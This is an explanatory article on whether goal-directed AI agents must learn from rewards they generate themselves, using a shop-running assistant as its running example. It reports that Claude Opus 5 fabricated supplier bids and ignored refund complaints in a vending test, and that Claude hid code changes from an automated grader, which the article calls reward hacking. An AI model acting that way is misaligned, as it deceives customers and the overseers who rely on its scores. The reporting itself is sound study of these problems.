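# Do AI agents need to learn from rewards they generate themselves?

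## What is a self-generated reward, and what is a prompted agent?

An AI agent repeatedly observes a situation, acts, and deals with the results. Engineers have two broad ways to make an agent work towards a goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward, which is a number scoring the outcome, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. The newer way uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Someone writes the goal in plain words, connects the model to tools such as email and a web browser, and lets it run. Some researchers argue that a system can pursue a goal over time only if it predicts future reward, acts on the prediction and keeps learning from the result. If so, an agent working on its own would have to generate its own rewards. Others hold that a capable language model can already pursue a goal over time when given the goal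 and some tools.

Part of this disagreement is about words, which are easier to sort out with the example of an assistant that must raise a small shop's profit over a year. Real versions of this assistant exist. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company, which develops the Claude language models, let one of them run an automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts how Andon Labs, the evaluation firm that helped with that project, later leased a shop in the same city and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

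### The vocabulary of reward

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the field's standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reduces learning from interaction to three signals that pass between the agent and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation (the state) and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. In the shop, a step might be a day, the state might be the stock, cash and prices, an action might be an order for more drinks, and the reward might be the day's profit.

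A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. Formally it gives a probability for each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A reward is a number that says how good the latest outcome was, and it serves to change the policy. Because a good action today may pay off only later, the agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

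Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the assistant can keep its present range and earn $100 in each of the next three months, or spend a month finding a better supplier and earn $0, $150 and $200. With γ at 0.9, the return is 100 + 90 + 81 = 271 for keeping the range and 0 + 135 + 162 = 297 for changing supplier. With γ at 0.5, the returns are 175 and 125, so keeping the range is better. A task that ends after one year can also use a γ of 1, which makes the return the sum of the profits.

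A value function is a learned prediction of the return from a state or an action under the agent's current policy. The component that holds this function and scores the policy's actions is called the critic. In their *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, since values only predict rewards. But they add that agents should choose actions by value, because a low reward now can still lead to higher rewards later, just as a shop can have a day of low takings and still be in a strong position.

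A world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. Unlike a value function, it doesn't estimate how good those events are. During Project Vend, a customer pointed out that the shop was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, but Claude didn't change the price. A decent world model of that office would have predicted poor sales.

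### From text prediction to a shopkeeper

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, describes in unusual detail how developers make a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The team trained the largest K2-Horizon model this way on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of agents at work. This training uses no reward, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. A model that has had only this training, and so has never been scored on the consequences of what it writes, is called a base model.

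The K2 team first used rewards in post-training, when it trained five specialist versions of the largest model for domains such as search and tool use. Each version acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a sealed-off computer. A verifier scored the outcome, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour the actions that had succeeded. The team then merged the specialists into a single model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations.

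Rewards can also come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces this method from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built to follow instructions, to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* that such training often treats each response as a separate case, whereas newer training for agents scores an entire sequence of actions. In the shop example, the older method would reward a courteous email to a supplier, while the newer one would reward the profit that eventually follows from the deal.

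Developers then usually freeze the weights. After that, what the model does for a particular user depends on its context, the text in its input. Some of what users type may be used to train a later model, but it doesn't change the weights of the copy working in the shop. Anthropic (2026), for example, states that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data that users have explicitly permitted for that purpose.

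A prompted agent is a language model with fixed weights that receives a goal in text and runs in a loop. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing again. Cui and colleagues describe this pattern, known as ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"), as a chain of thought, action and observation.

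Project Vend used a prompted agent. The prompt told Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Its tools let it search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The shop lost money. When an employee questioned giving a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions only as a longer-term possibility.

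*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the experiment's second phase, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared after the company brought in newer models, better tools and revised instructions. The models still had no specific training in shopkeeping. The three changes overlapped, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

Most of the models used as prompted agents in 2026 appear to have been trained with rewards. OpenAI states that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Bikel, 2026) describes a partial exception, in which an existing open model gained agentic skill by being fine-tuned on synthetic records of agents completing tasks.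 This is imitation, although the underlying model may have been trained with rewards earlier. A prompted agent that runs a shop well therefore shows at most that a model can manage without rewards for shopkeeping in particular, not that it can manage without rewards altogether.

### Four questions that the debate often merges

Someone who says the shop assistant "has no reward" may mean that it has no signal of better and worse, that it does not predict the signal, that the signal comes from somebody else, or that the assistant has stopped learning. These are separate claims, since one can be true of a system while another is false.

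The shop assistant does have some kind of signal, because its balance appears in the context and the prompt makes clear that more is better. The balance is a reward only if someone uses it to train the model. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on the money left at the end. That score is a measurement used to rank models, and it changes no model's policy unless a developer trains with it. The choice of score matters whether it is used for ranking or training, because a final balance does not count misconduct against the agent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive run Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

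A system shaped by reward need not predict that reward. Sutton and Barto's *Introduction* gives the example of evolutionary methods, which run many fixed policies, keep those that collected the most reward, vary them at random and repeat, without estimating a value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a language-model training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also works without a critic, as Cui and colleagues explain. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the successes get +1 and the failures −1, and the update makes responses like the successful ones more likely. A model trained this way may still predict in text that a discount will cost the shop $40. Whether such sentences serve as a value function is part of what researchers dispute.

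The environment, the designer and the agent often produce a reward signal together. The textbook describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It gains 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A designer chose those numbers, but events in the office determine when the robot receives them. Shop profit works the same way. Both are grounded rewards, meaning that they depend on what happened. A rater's opinion of an untried pricing plan is not grounded in this sense. The verifiers in K2-Horizon supply verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer.

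A model can learn before or during use, through changes to its weights or its context. The K2 team's training changed the weights before release. The notes in Project Vend changed the context during use, which is called in-context learning when it alters the model's behaviour. Continual learning means changing the weights throughout use, with no separate training phase. Notes can be a fragile substitute for it, because an agent may store a rule without acting on it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of rules it had written itself. The people around an agent can also learn from its failures. Anthropic staff did this in the second phase of Project Vend, where one of the most effective changes was a procedure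 they added to the prompt that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

### Three meanings of "self-generated"

Under a strict reading of the textbook reinforcement learning framework, an agent cannot generate its own reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. That includes the reward, even when the agent's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task. An agent with full control over its reward could give itself the maximum without doing the task. The phrase "self-generated reward" makes sense only if "agent" means the whole installed system, the policy together with any parts that score its results. Even then, people use the phrase for three different numbers.

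A self-generated reward is one that the system computes from its own observations. For example, the shop software reads the till every evening, subtracts the costs and passes the difference to the part that updates its policy. A designer wrote the formula, but nobody outside the system scores the day. Intrinsic rewards are also self-generated. They reward novelty or learning, independently of any outside task. The shop software might, for instance, get a bonus whenever sales differ from its forecast.

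A reward can also come from a model grading its own output. For example, an assistant drafts a pricing plan, the same model marks it out of ten, and training favours plans with high marks. No customer has bought anything, so the mark is only as good as the model's judgement. Anthropic had this problem in the second phase of its shop, although there the judgements guided the work and were not used as a training reward. It gave the shopkeeper a "CEO", Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents shared many blind spots. A separate grader can also be fooled. In some training exercises, Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from an automated grader so that its work would pass. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high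 reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

"Self-generated reward" can also refer to the teaching signal that a value function supplies. Suppose the assistant's value function predicts $900 of profit for the rest of the month. The day brings in $50, a supplier cancels, and the prediction for the remaining days drops to $700. Without discounting, the day went $150 worse than predicted (50 + 700 − 900 = −150). This difference is called the temporal-difference error, and a learning system can use it to adjust its predictions and policy that evening, before the month ends. The system generates this error internally at every step, but the error measures a change in predicted reward and is not itself a reward. Without rewards there would be nothing to predict, so even an agent with an excellent value function needs a source of reward, such as the till, a rater, a verifier or its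 own judgement.

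## Why might pursuing a goal over time require predicting reward?

A shop assistant that signs a supply contract in January may not find out until December whether the contract was a good idea. Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, thinks that a system in this position has to predict its reward. He made the case in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. Put in order, his remarks give an argument with four premises:

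1. The results that matter often come long after the actions that caused them.
2. The agent has to choose its actions before those results arrive.
3. To choose well, it therefore needs a present estimate of later success.
4. It must learn that estimate from what happens to it, because nobody can supply it in advance.

If all four premises are true, an agent can pursue a distant goal only by predicting reward and continuing to learn. The first two describe almost any long task, so the dispute is over the third and fourth.

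### Goals and right actions

Sutton sees intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that without a goal no action is better than another. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can try an action and find out whether it was right. Sutton sees no equivalent in a language model trained to imitate text. The model learns what people wrote in various situations, but when it later says something to a user, it gets no feedback on whether that was right. Patel suggested that the model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because predicting the text doesn't influence what text arrives.

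The models that had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a harder case for Sutton. He accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof and that its makers had in some way given it that goal. But he considered mathematics a special case, closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world responds. His concession matters because developers now use verifiable rewards well beyond mathematics. The K2 team, for instance, scored its specialist models on search and tool use, so during that training there was a right thing to do. Sutton's complaint applies in full only to base models. For a model trained with rewards and then frozen, the only part that still applies is that nothing that happens in the shop will change the weights.

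A prompt that asks for profit also makes a loss-making order a mistake, but Sutton thinks the agent must be able to notice the mistake and change as a result. When Patel pointed out that a language model can say how it expects a user to reply, Sutton objected that an unexpected reply would not surprise the model or lead it to adjust. Patel thought models do adjust within their context, for example when they give up on a failing approach to a maths problem and start again.

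The third premise is too strong, because an agent can act well without estimating anything. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) explains that when the workings of an environment are simple and fully known, an engineer can derive the best actions mathematically and the agent doesn't need to learn. The evolutionary methods mentioned earlier don't estimate values either. In both cases, the finished agent only has to follow its policy, because a designer or a selection process has already separated good policies from bad ones.

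Sutton defends the fourth premise with what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything beforehand. For example, a new employee becomes useful by getting to know one company and its particular clients. The hypothesis is plausible for such details, but it doesn't follow that an agent must learn everything from its own experience. Someone who has never run a shop can learn from a book that giving a discount to nearly every customer is a bad idea.

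### How a prediction can reward a step

Patel asked how an agent could learn the estimate for itself when the reward is as rare as the sale of a start-up, which might come once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning. In chess, he said, the value function predicts the final outcome. Capturing a piece raises the prediction, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Similarly, a founder who makes progress comes to believe the company is more likely to succeed, and that belief "rewards the steps along the way".

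A very small example shows the mechanism. An agent starts at A, moves to B and then reaches a goal, where it receives a reward of 1. There are no other rewards. The agent stores a value V for A and for B, both 0 at first, and updates the value of a state each time it leaves that state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the next state and r is the reward received on the way. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, now with discounting. The discount rate γ is 0.9. The learning rate α, which sets how far each error moves the value, is 0.5. The run ends at the goal, so the goal has a value of 0.

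On the first run, the step from A to B brings no reward and leads to a state with a value of 0, so the error is 0 and V(A) doesn't change. The step from B to the goal brings a reward of 1 where the agent had predicted 0. The error is 1, and V(B) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second run, the step from A to B still brings no reward, but V(B) is now 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises V(A) to 0.225. At B the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(B) to 0.75.

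| Run | Error on leaving A | New V(A) | Error on leaving B | New V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the second run, moving from A to B brought no reward but produced a positive error of 0.45, which is what Sutton means by rewarding a step. A system that also adjusts its policy would use that error to make the move more likely. If A also led to a dead end with a value of 0, the agent would already have a reason to prefer B.

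In this example, waiting for the result would have worked better. A learner that waits until the end of each run, and then moves each value halfway to the return it got, gives A a value of 0.45 after one run and 0.675 after two. Temporal-difference learning works better when results depend partly on luck and different paths pass through the same situation. Suppose the shop assistant has reached the final round of a price negotiation 100 times and got a good deal in 10 of them, so the final round has a value of about 0.1. It then tries a new opening offer, reaches the final round and happens to get the deal. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, a learner that uses only the final result raises the value of the new offer from 0 to 0.5. Temporal-difference learning raises it to 0.05, which is closer to the 10% success rate in the 100 earlier negotiations.

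*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) provided the first formal results on such methods. Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday, whereas a conventional method makes no change until Saturday. The two methods are closely related because the error in a forecast is the sum of the changes that follow it. If the forecasts are 50%, 75% and 60% and then it rains, the changes are +25, −15 and +40 percentage points, which add up to Monday's error of +50.

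Sutton used this fact to prove that, when predictions are weighted sums of the observed data, one version of his method makes exactly the same total adjustment as a standard method that waits for the outcome. That version spreads the calculation over time and often needs far less memory. Other versions, including the one in the table, make different adjustments, and Sutton argued that on most real problems they learn more from the same experience. These are good reasons to use temporal-difference learning, but they don't show that an agent needs it. The method is also not specific to goals, since a system can use it to predict rain without preferring any particular weather.

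### What a value function saves

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the research company Safe Superintelligence, discussed value functions with Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. He pointed out that a model trained only on the grade for its final solution learns nothing during the thousands of actions or steps of thought before it. A value function lets the model learn sooner. If the model spends a thousand steps on one approach to a problem and then concludes that the approach is unpromising, that conclusion can already count against the decision to try it.

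Citing DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, Patel objected that there are so many possible paths through a problem that it may be hard to learn how much a half-finished attempt is worth. For example, a programmer may pursue a wrong idea, go back and still end up with working code. Sutskever thought this might be difficult but that deep learning could do it, and he expected developers to use value functions in future if they weren't already.

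He then conceded that anything one can do with a value function, one can also do without it, "just more slowly". He thought the more fundamental problem was that models generalise so much worse than people. If he is right, the third premise should say only that an agent learns faster with a present estimate of later success. Researchers can test that claim by comparing agents trained with and without a critic.

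A large enough difference in speed can still make a method impractical. GRPO, the critic-free method described earlier, compares several attempts at the same task. If each attempt means spending ten years building a company, comparing four attempts takes forty years, or four companies built at once. Simulation avoids this problem where a good simulator exists. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that reinforcement learning works well in games because a computer can play them many times in parallel, whereas in the real world every action takes time and some mistakes are fatal.

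The concession also assumes that a grade eventually arrives. In Sutskever's other example, a teenager learning to drive, nobody scores each attempt, but the teenager immediately senses how well or badly the driving is going and is ready after about ten hours. Sutskever attributes this to the human value function. Here the value function does more than save time, because there may be no final score to wait for. But a value function has to predict something, and the teenager's sense of driving badly presumably rests on more basic reactions, such as fear of a crash, that existed before the first lesson.

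### Planning with built-in costs

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, proposes an agent with those basic reactions built in. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up (Brown University, 2026). His proposed agent predicts how well things will go but does very little reinforcement learning.

In Dawid and LeCun's design, the agent tries to keep a cost low, where a cost is a negative reward. Two modules calculate this cost. The intrinsic cost module is hard-wired, so training can't alter it, and it plays the role of basic needs such as hunger and pain. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. To choose an action, the agent estimates the current state of the world, proposes a sequence of actions, uses its world model to predict where they would lead, and calculates the cost of the predicted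 states. Because every component is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost, and use this to improve the plan before acting.

In the example with A, B and the goal, an agent that already had a correct world model and knew that the goal was worth reaching would take the right path on its first run, without needing to learn V(A) or V(B). But if it could look only one step ahead, it would see from A that nothing good happens at B, and it would need a critic to estimate what comes after B. How much an agent needs a critic therefore depends partly on how far ahead it can plan.

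In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) extends the design to long tasks by planning at several levels. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and predicts that the traveller should first be at an airport. Getting to the airport becomes the goal for the level below, which chooses between a taxi and a train. LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of such planning, except to adjust the agent's world model or critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. His reason is that rewards carry little information. In slides from a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that a reward provides a few bits for some samples, while predicting missing parts of the data, such as the next frames of a video, provides millions of bits per sample.

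Sutton would accept some of this. His own agent consists of a policy, a value function, a component that works out the current state, and a world model. He told Patel that the world model learns from everything the agent senses and that reward is a small but crucial part of what it learns. He and LeCun differ mainly in how much they expect trial and error to contribute. LeCun accepts the third premise, at least for agents that plan, and weakens the fourth. Much of his agent's knowledge could come from watching the world, and its most basic objectives come from a designer.

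Dupoux, LeCun and Malik acknowledge in their joint paper that systems trained by observation alone have difficulty telling correlation from causation. For example, sales of umbrellas and raincoats rise together, but an assistant that cuts the price of umbrellas shouldn't expect to sell more raincoats. Learning through action avoids this problem, but it usually takes a great many attempts and depends on a well-specified reward. The three researchers therefore propose combining learning from observation with learning through action.

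The built-in cost must also be specified carefully. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024), a summary of LeCun's 2022 position paper, quotes him as wanting behaviour to come from intrinsic objectives instead of external rewards. This moves the scoring inside the agent, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a cost. A forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, calls his plan vague and links to a critique of this part of it. If the shopkeeper's only built-in cost is lost money, better planning could just help it avoid refunds it owes.

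LeCun's low opinion of language models is separate from his design. LeCun (2026) claims in a lecture that agents based on language models map situations directly to actions and cannot predict the effects, unlike the systems his company is building. His 2024 slides listed mathematics and tool use as weaknesses of language models, but models have since become good at both. Prompted agents also predict the outcome in writing before they act, although it is debatable how much those predictions guide the action.

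### Evidence from brains and behaviour

Sutton and Sutskever both use animals and people as evidence. Sutton says that a squirrel never gets examples of the right action and has to try things and see what happens. He adds that imitation is not one of the basic processes of animal learning. Evidence from children only partly supports this. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants learn to walk by trial and error and don't start by copying how adults move. But they also learn by observation, as when they become specialised in human faces between six and nine months, and a toddler with a new toy may copy another child. Patel gives the example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has so many steps that people have to learn it from their elders. Sutton agrees, but describes such learning as a small addition to trial and error. Even if it is small, it matters here because a person who copies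 a seal hunter is pursuing a distant goal with knowledge that came from other people's successes.

The best-known biological evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Sutton noted in 1988 that researchers had already used temporal-difference methods to model how animals learn to associate a cue with food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected these methods to recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys. At first, the cells fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due.

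The example with A and B behaves the same way once learning is complete. If the agent finds itself at A without warning, the error is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. When it reaches the goal as expected, the error is 0. If the goal gives no reward, the error is −1.

More recent experiments have complicated the view that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations*, proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from an important event to its likely cause. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response grew as the mice got used to the rewards, which a prediction error should not do. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Adapts the Rate of Learning from Action*, found that dopamine in mice behaved more like a control on how fast the animal's policy changes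 than like an error in predicted value. But Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Contingency Explains Behavior and Dopamine Signals during Associative Learning*, concluded that temporal-difference learning, which relies on prediction errors, can account for mouse dopamine if the model represents the animal's situation properly.

The arithmetic in the table works whether or not dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, so engineers can keep using it in machines. If dopamine does carry one, then the method proved useful in brains, but it may not be the only one that works.

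Psychologists have a more direct test of whether an animal is acting to reach a goal. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. They then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that caused nausea. When they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing, rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the others.

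A stored reward prediction can't explain this result. Pressing the lever had never led to a bad outcome, so a value learned by the formula above would still have been high. To press less, a rat had to know which food the lever produced and combine that knowledge with its new dislike of the food. Adams found in a follow-up that rats with much more practice kept pressing anyway, which psychologists call a habit. Dupoux and colleagues accordingly match habits with reinforcement learning that has no world model, and goal-directed behaviour with the kind that has one. However, in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to create habits in people through long practice.

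These findings are a problem for an argument that rests on stored values alone, because such values don't explain the behaviour that most clearly counts as goal-directed. The findings fit an agent that plans with a world model, whether LeCun's or Sutton's. The test can also be applied to machines. An AI agent prompted to run a shop would pass a simple version if it read about a safety problem with a drink and immediately stopped ordering it, without having learned a value for that order. Passing would show that the agent can connect an action to an outcome and the outcome to its goal, but not that it can learn such connections for itself.

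Sutskever's evidence is a case he recalled reading about, in which a man lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions shape the human value function and that people may need them to act effectively. He gave no source, but the story resembles that of Elliot, a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error* (1994). After surgery for a brain tumour that had damaged his frontal lobes, Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, but he lost his job and put his savings into ventures that failed.

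In *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) asked healthy people and patients with prefrontal damage to draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost money overall because of occasional large penalties. The other two paid $50 a card and made money overall. Healthy people moved to the better decks, while the patients kept returning to the worse ones. The patients may have had trouble changing a prediction, rather than predicting later losses in the first place. In the original task, the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah (2005) reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with this kind of damage did about as well as healthy people.

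The patients show that a person can talk and reason well and still make poor choices over time, which is a reason to be wary of judging an agent by its test scores. But their cases can't show that a machine needs emotions or a separate critic. Sutskever thought a language model might acquire something like a value function from pre-training, though he didn't consider it obvious. A brain injury also tends to damage several abilities at once, whereas researchers can remove the critic from a learning program and leave the rest unchanged.

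## Does theory prove that goal-directed agents need reward?

Comparing programs with and without a critic can show what helps a particular agent, but showing that every agent with a goal needs reward would take a proof. Theorists have proved a good deal about which goals a reward can express and what an agent must know to reach many different goals. Some of these results support parts of Sutton's argument, but none shows that an agent must receive or predict a reward.

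### Which goals a reward can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In "Reward is enough" (2021), he, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the stronger proposal that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent develops perception, language and planning because they help it collect reward.

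In his lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, Sutton presents reward as a sufficient way to formulate goals. He acknowledges that many people find a single number too limited to represent aims such as raising a family or saving the planet. He also notes that the standard AI textbook defines a goal as a state of the world to reach, so reward is not the only way to formulate goals.

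In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when the hypothesis holds. They define a history as everything the agent observes and does, and treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward and a discount rate that may vary from step to step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

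Four of the conditions come from the economic theory of expected utility. The preferences must rank any two options or treat them as equal, and they must not be circular. For any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth condition, independence, is easier to break. It requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.

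Suppose a shop owner wants the highest profit that keeps the risk of bankruptcy below 5%. Plan A carries no risk, while plan B is more profitable but carries a risk of 8%, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner carries out the chosen plan or closes the shop without going bankrupt. The risk under B falls to 4%, so the owner prefers B. Because adding the same coin toss to both plans reverses the owner's preference, no reward of the kind Bowling and colleagues describe can represent this goal.

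The fifth condition concerns delay. Without discounting, it requires the owner not to mind whether a day's closure comes at the start of a good year or a bad year, if the two are equally likely. If preferences meet only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory might be unable to calculate it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing a goal as reward rules out values that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. An owner who refuses to put any price on a worker's safety may have such values.

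In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied the rewards that reinforcement learning normally uses, which depend only on the current step. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each definition they found tasks that no such reward can express.

One of their examples can be adapted to the shop. On both Monday and Tuesday, the assistant can order stock or wait. The owner considers all plans with at most one order equally good, and a plan with two orders unacceptable. Let x be the extra reward for ordering on Monday and y the extra reward for ordering on Tuesday. The acceptable plans then score 0, x and y. These scores are equal only if x and y are both 0, but then the unacceptable plan also scores 0.

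The designer can avoid this problem by including Monday's order in Tuesday's state, so that the reward can penalise a second order. Alternatively, the owner can allow the acceptable plans to score differently. A penalty of 1 per order then gives the acceptable plans scores of 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one −2.

Rewards of this kind also fall short when the goal is to act randomly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that none of them makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that policy is optimal, always playing rock must be optimal too.

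These exceptions show that an ordinary reward cannot capture every goal, but they barely weaken Sutton's argument about the shop, because yearly profit is easy to write as a reward.

### Describing a goal as reward

Even when a reward can represent a goal, the agent pursuing the goal may never receive it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple way to construct a reward for any policy that always responds to a state in the same way. The reward is +1 for the action the policy chooses and −1 for any other action, which makes the policy optimal. A thermostat maximises a reward of this kind, which assigns +1 to switching on the heating when the room is cold, but the thermostat doesn't receive rewards, predict them or learn.

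Bowling and colleagues suggest in a footnote that reinforcement learning might be necessary as well as sufficient for intelligence. If the reward hypothesis is true, a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly". They explain this as a reduction between two problems, meaning that a solution to one can serve as a solution to the other. Such a reduction doesn't show that the agent itself must receive reward. For example, an accountant could score a shop assistant's year in dollars, and a better assistant would get a higher score, even if neither assistant ever saw the accounts.

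Abel and colleagues suggest treating reward as a way for a designer to convey a task to a learner, not as a definition of the task. On this view, a designer could also convey the task in other ways, such as a written instruction. Proofs about what rewards can express don't show whether an instruction works as well, because that depends on how the agent learns and behaves.

### What a capable agent must know

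In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals. They assumed only that ability and left out reward.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It always sees the current state. The simplest goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of these sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to complete a series of repairs or else find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

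The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A prompted agent has roughly this form, with the goal in its prompt. The theorem also assumes the policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

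An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a supplier delivers on time with a probability of 0.73. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: place ten orders of which at most k arrive on time, or place ten orders of which more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, so the observer can see its choice without waiting for any deliveries.

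The observer repeats the question with higher and higher values of k:

| k | Chance that at most k arrive on time | Chance that more than k do | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 73% | More than k |
| 7 | 53% | 47% | At most k |

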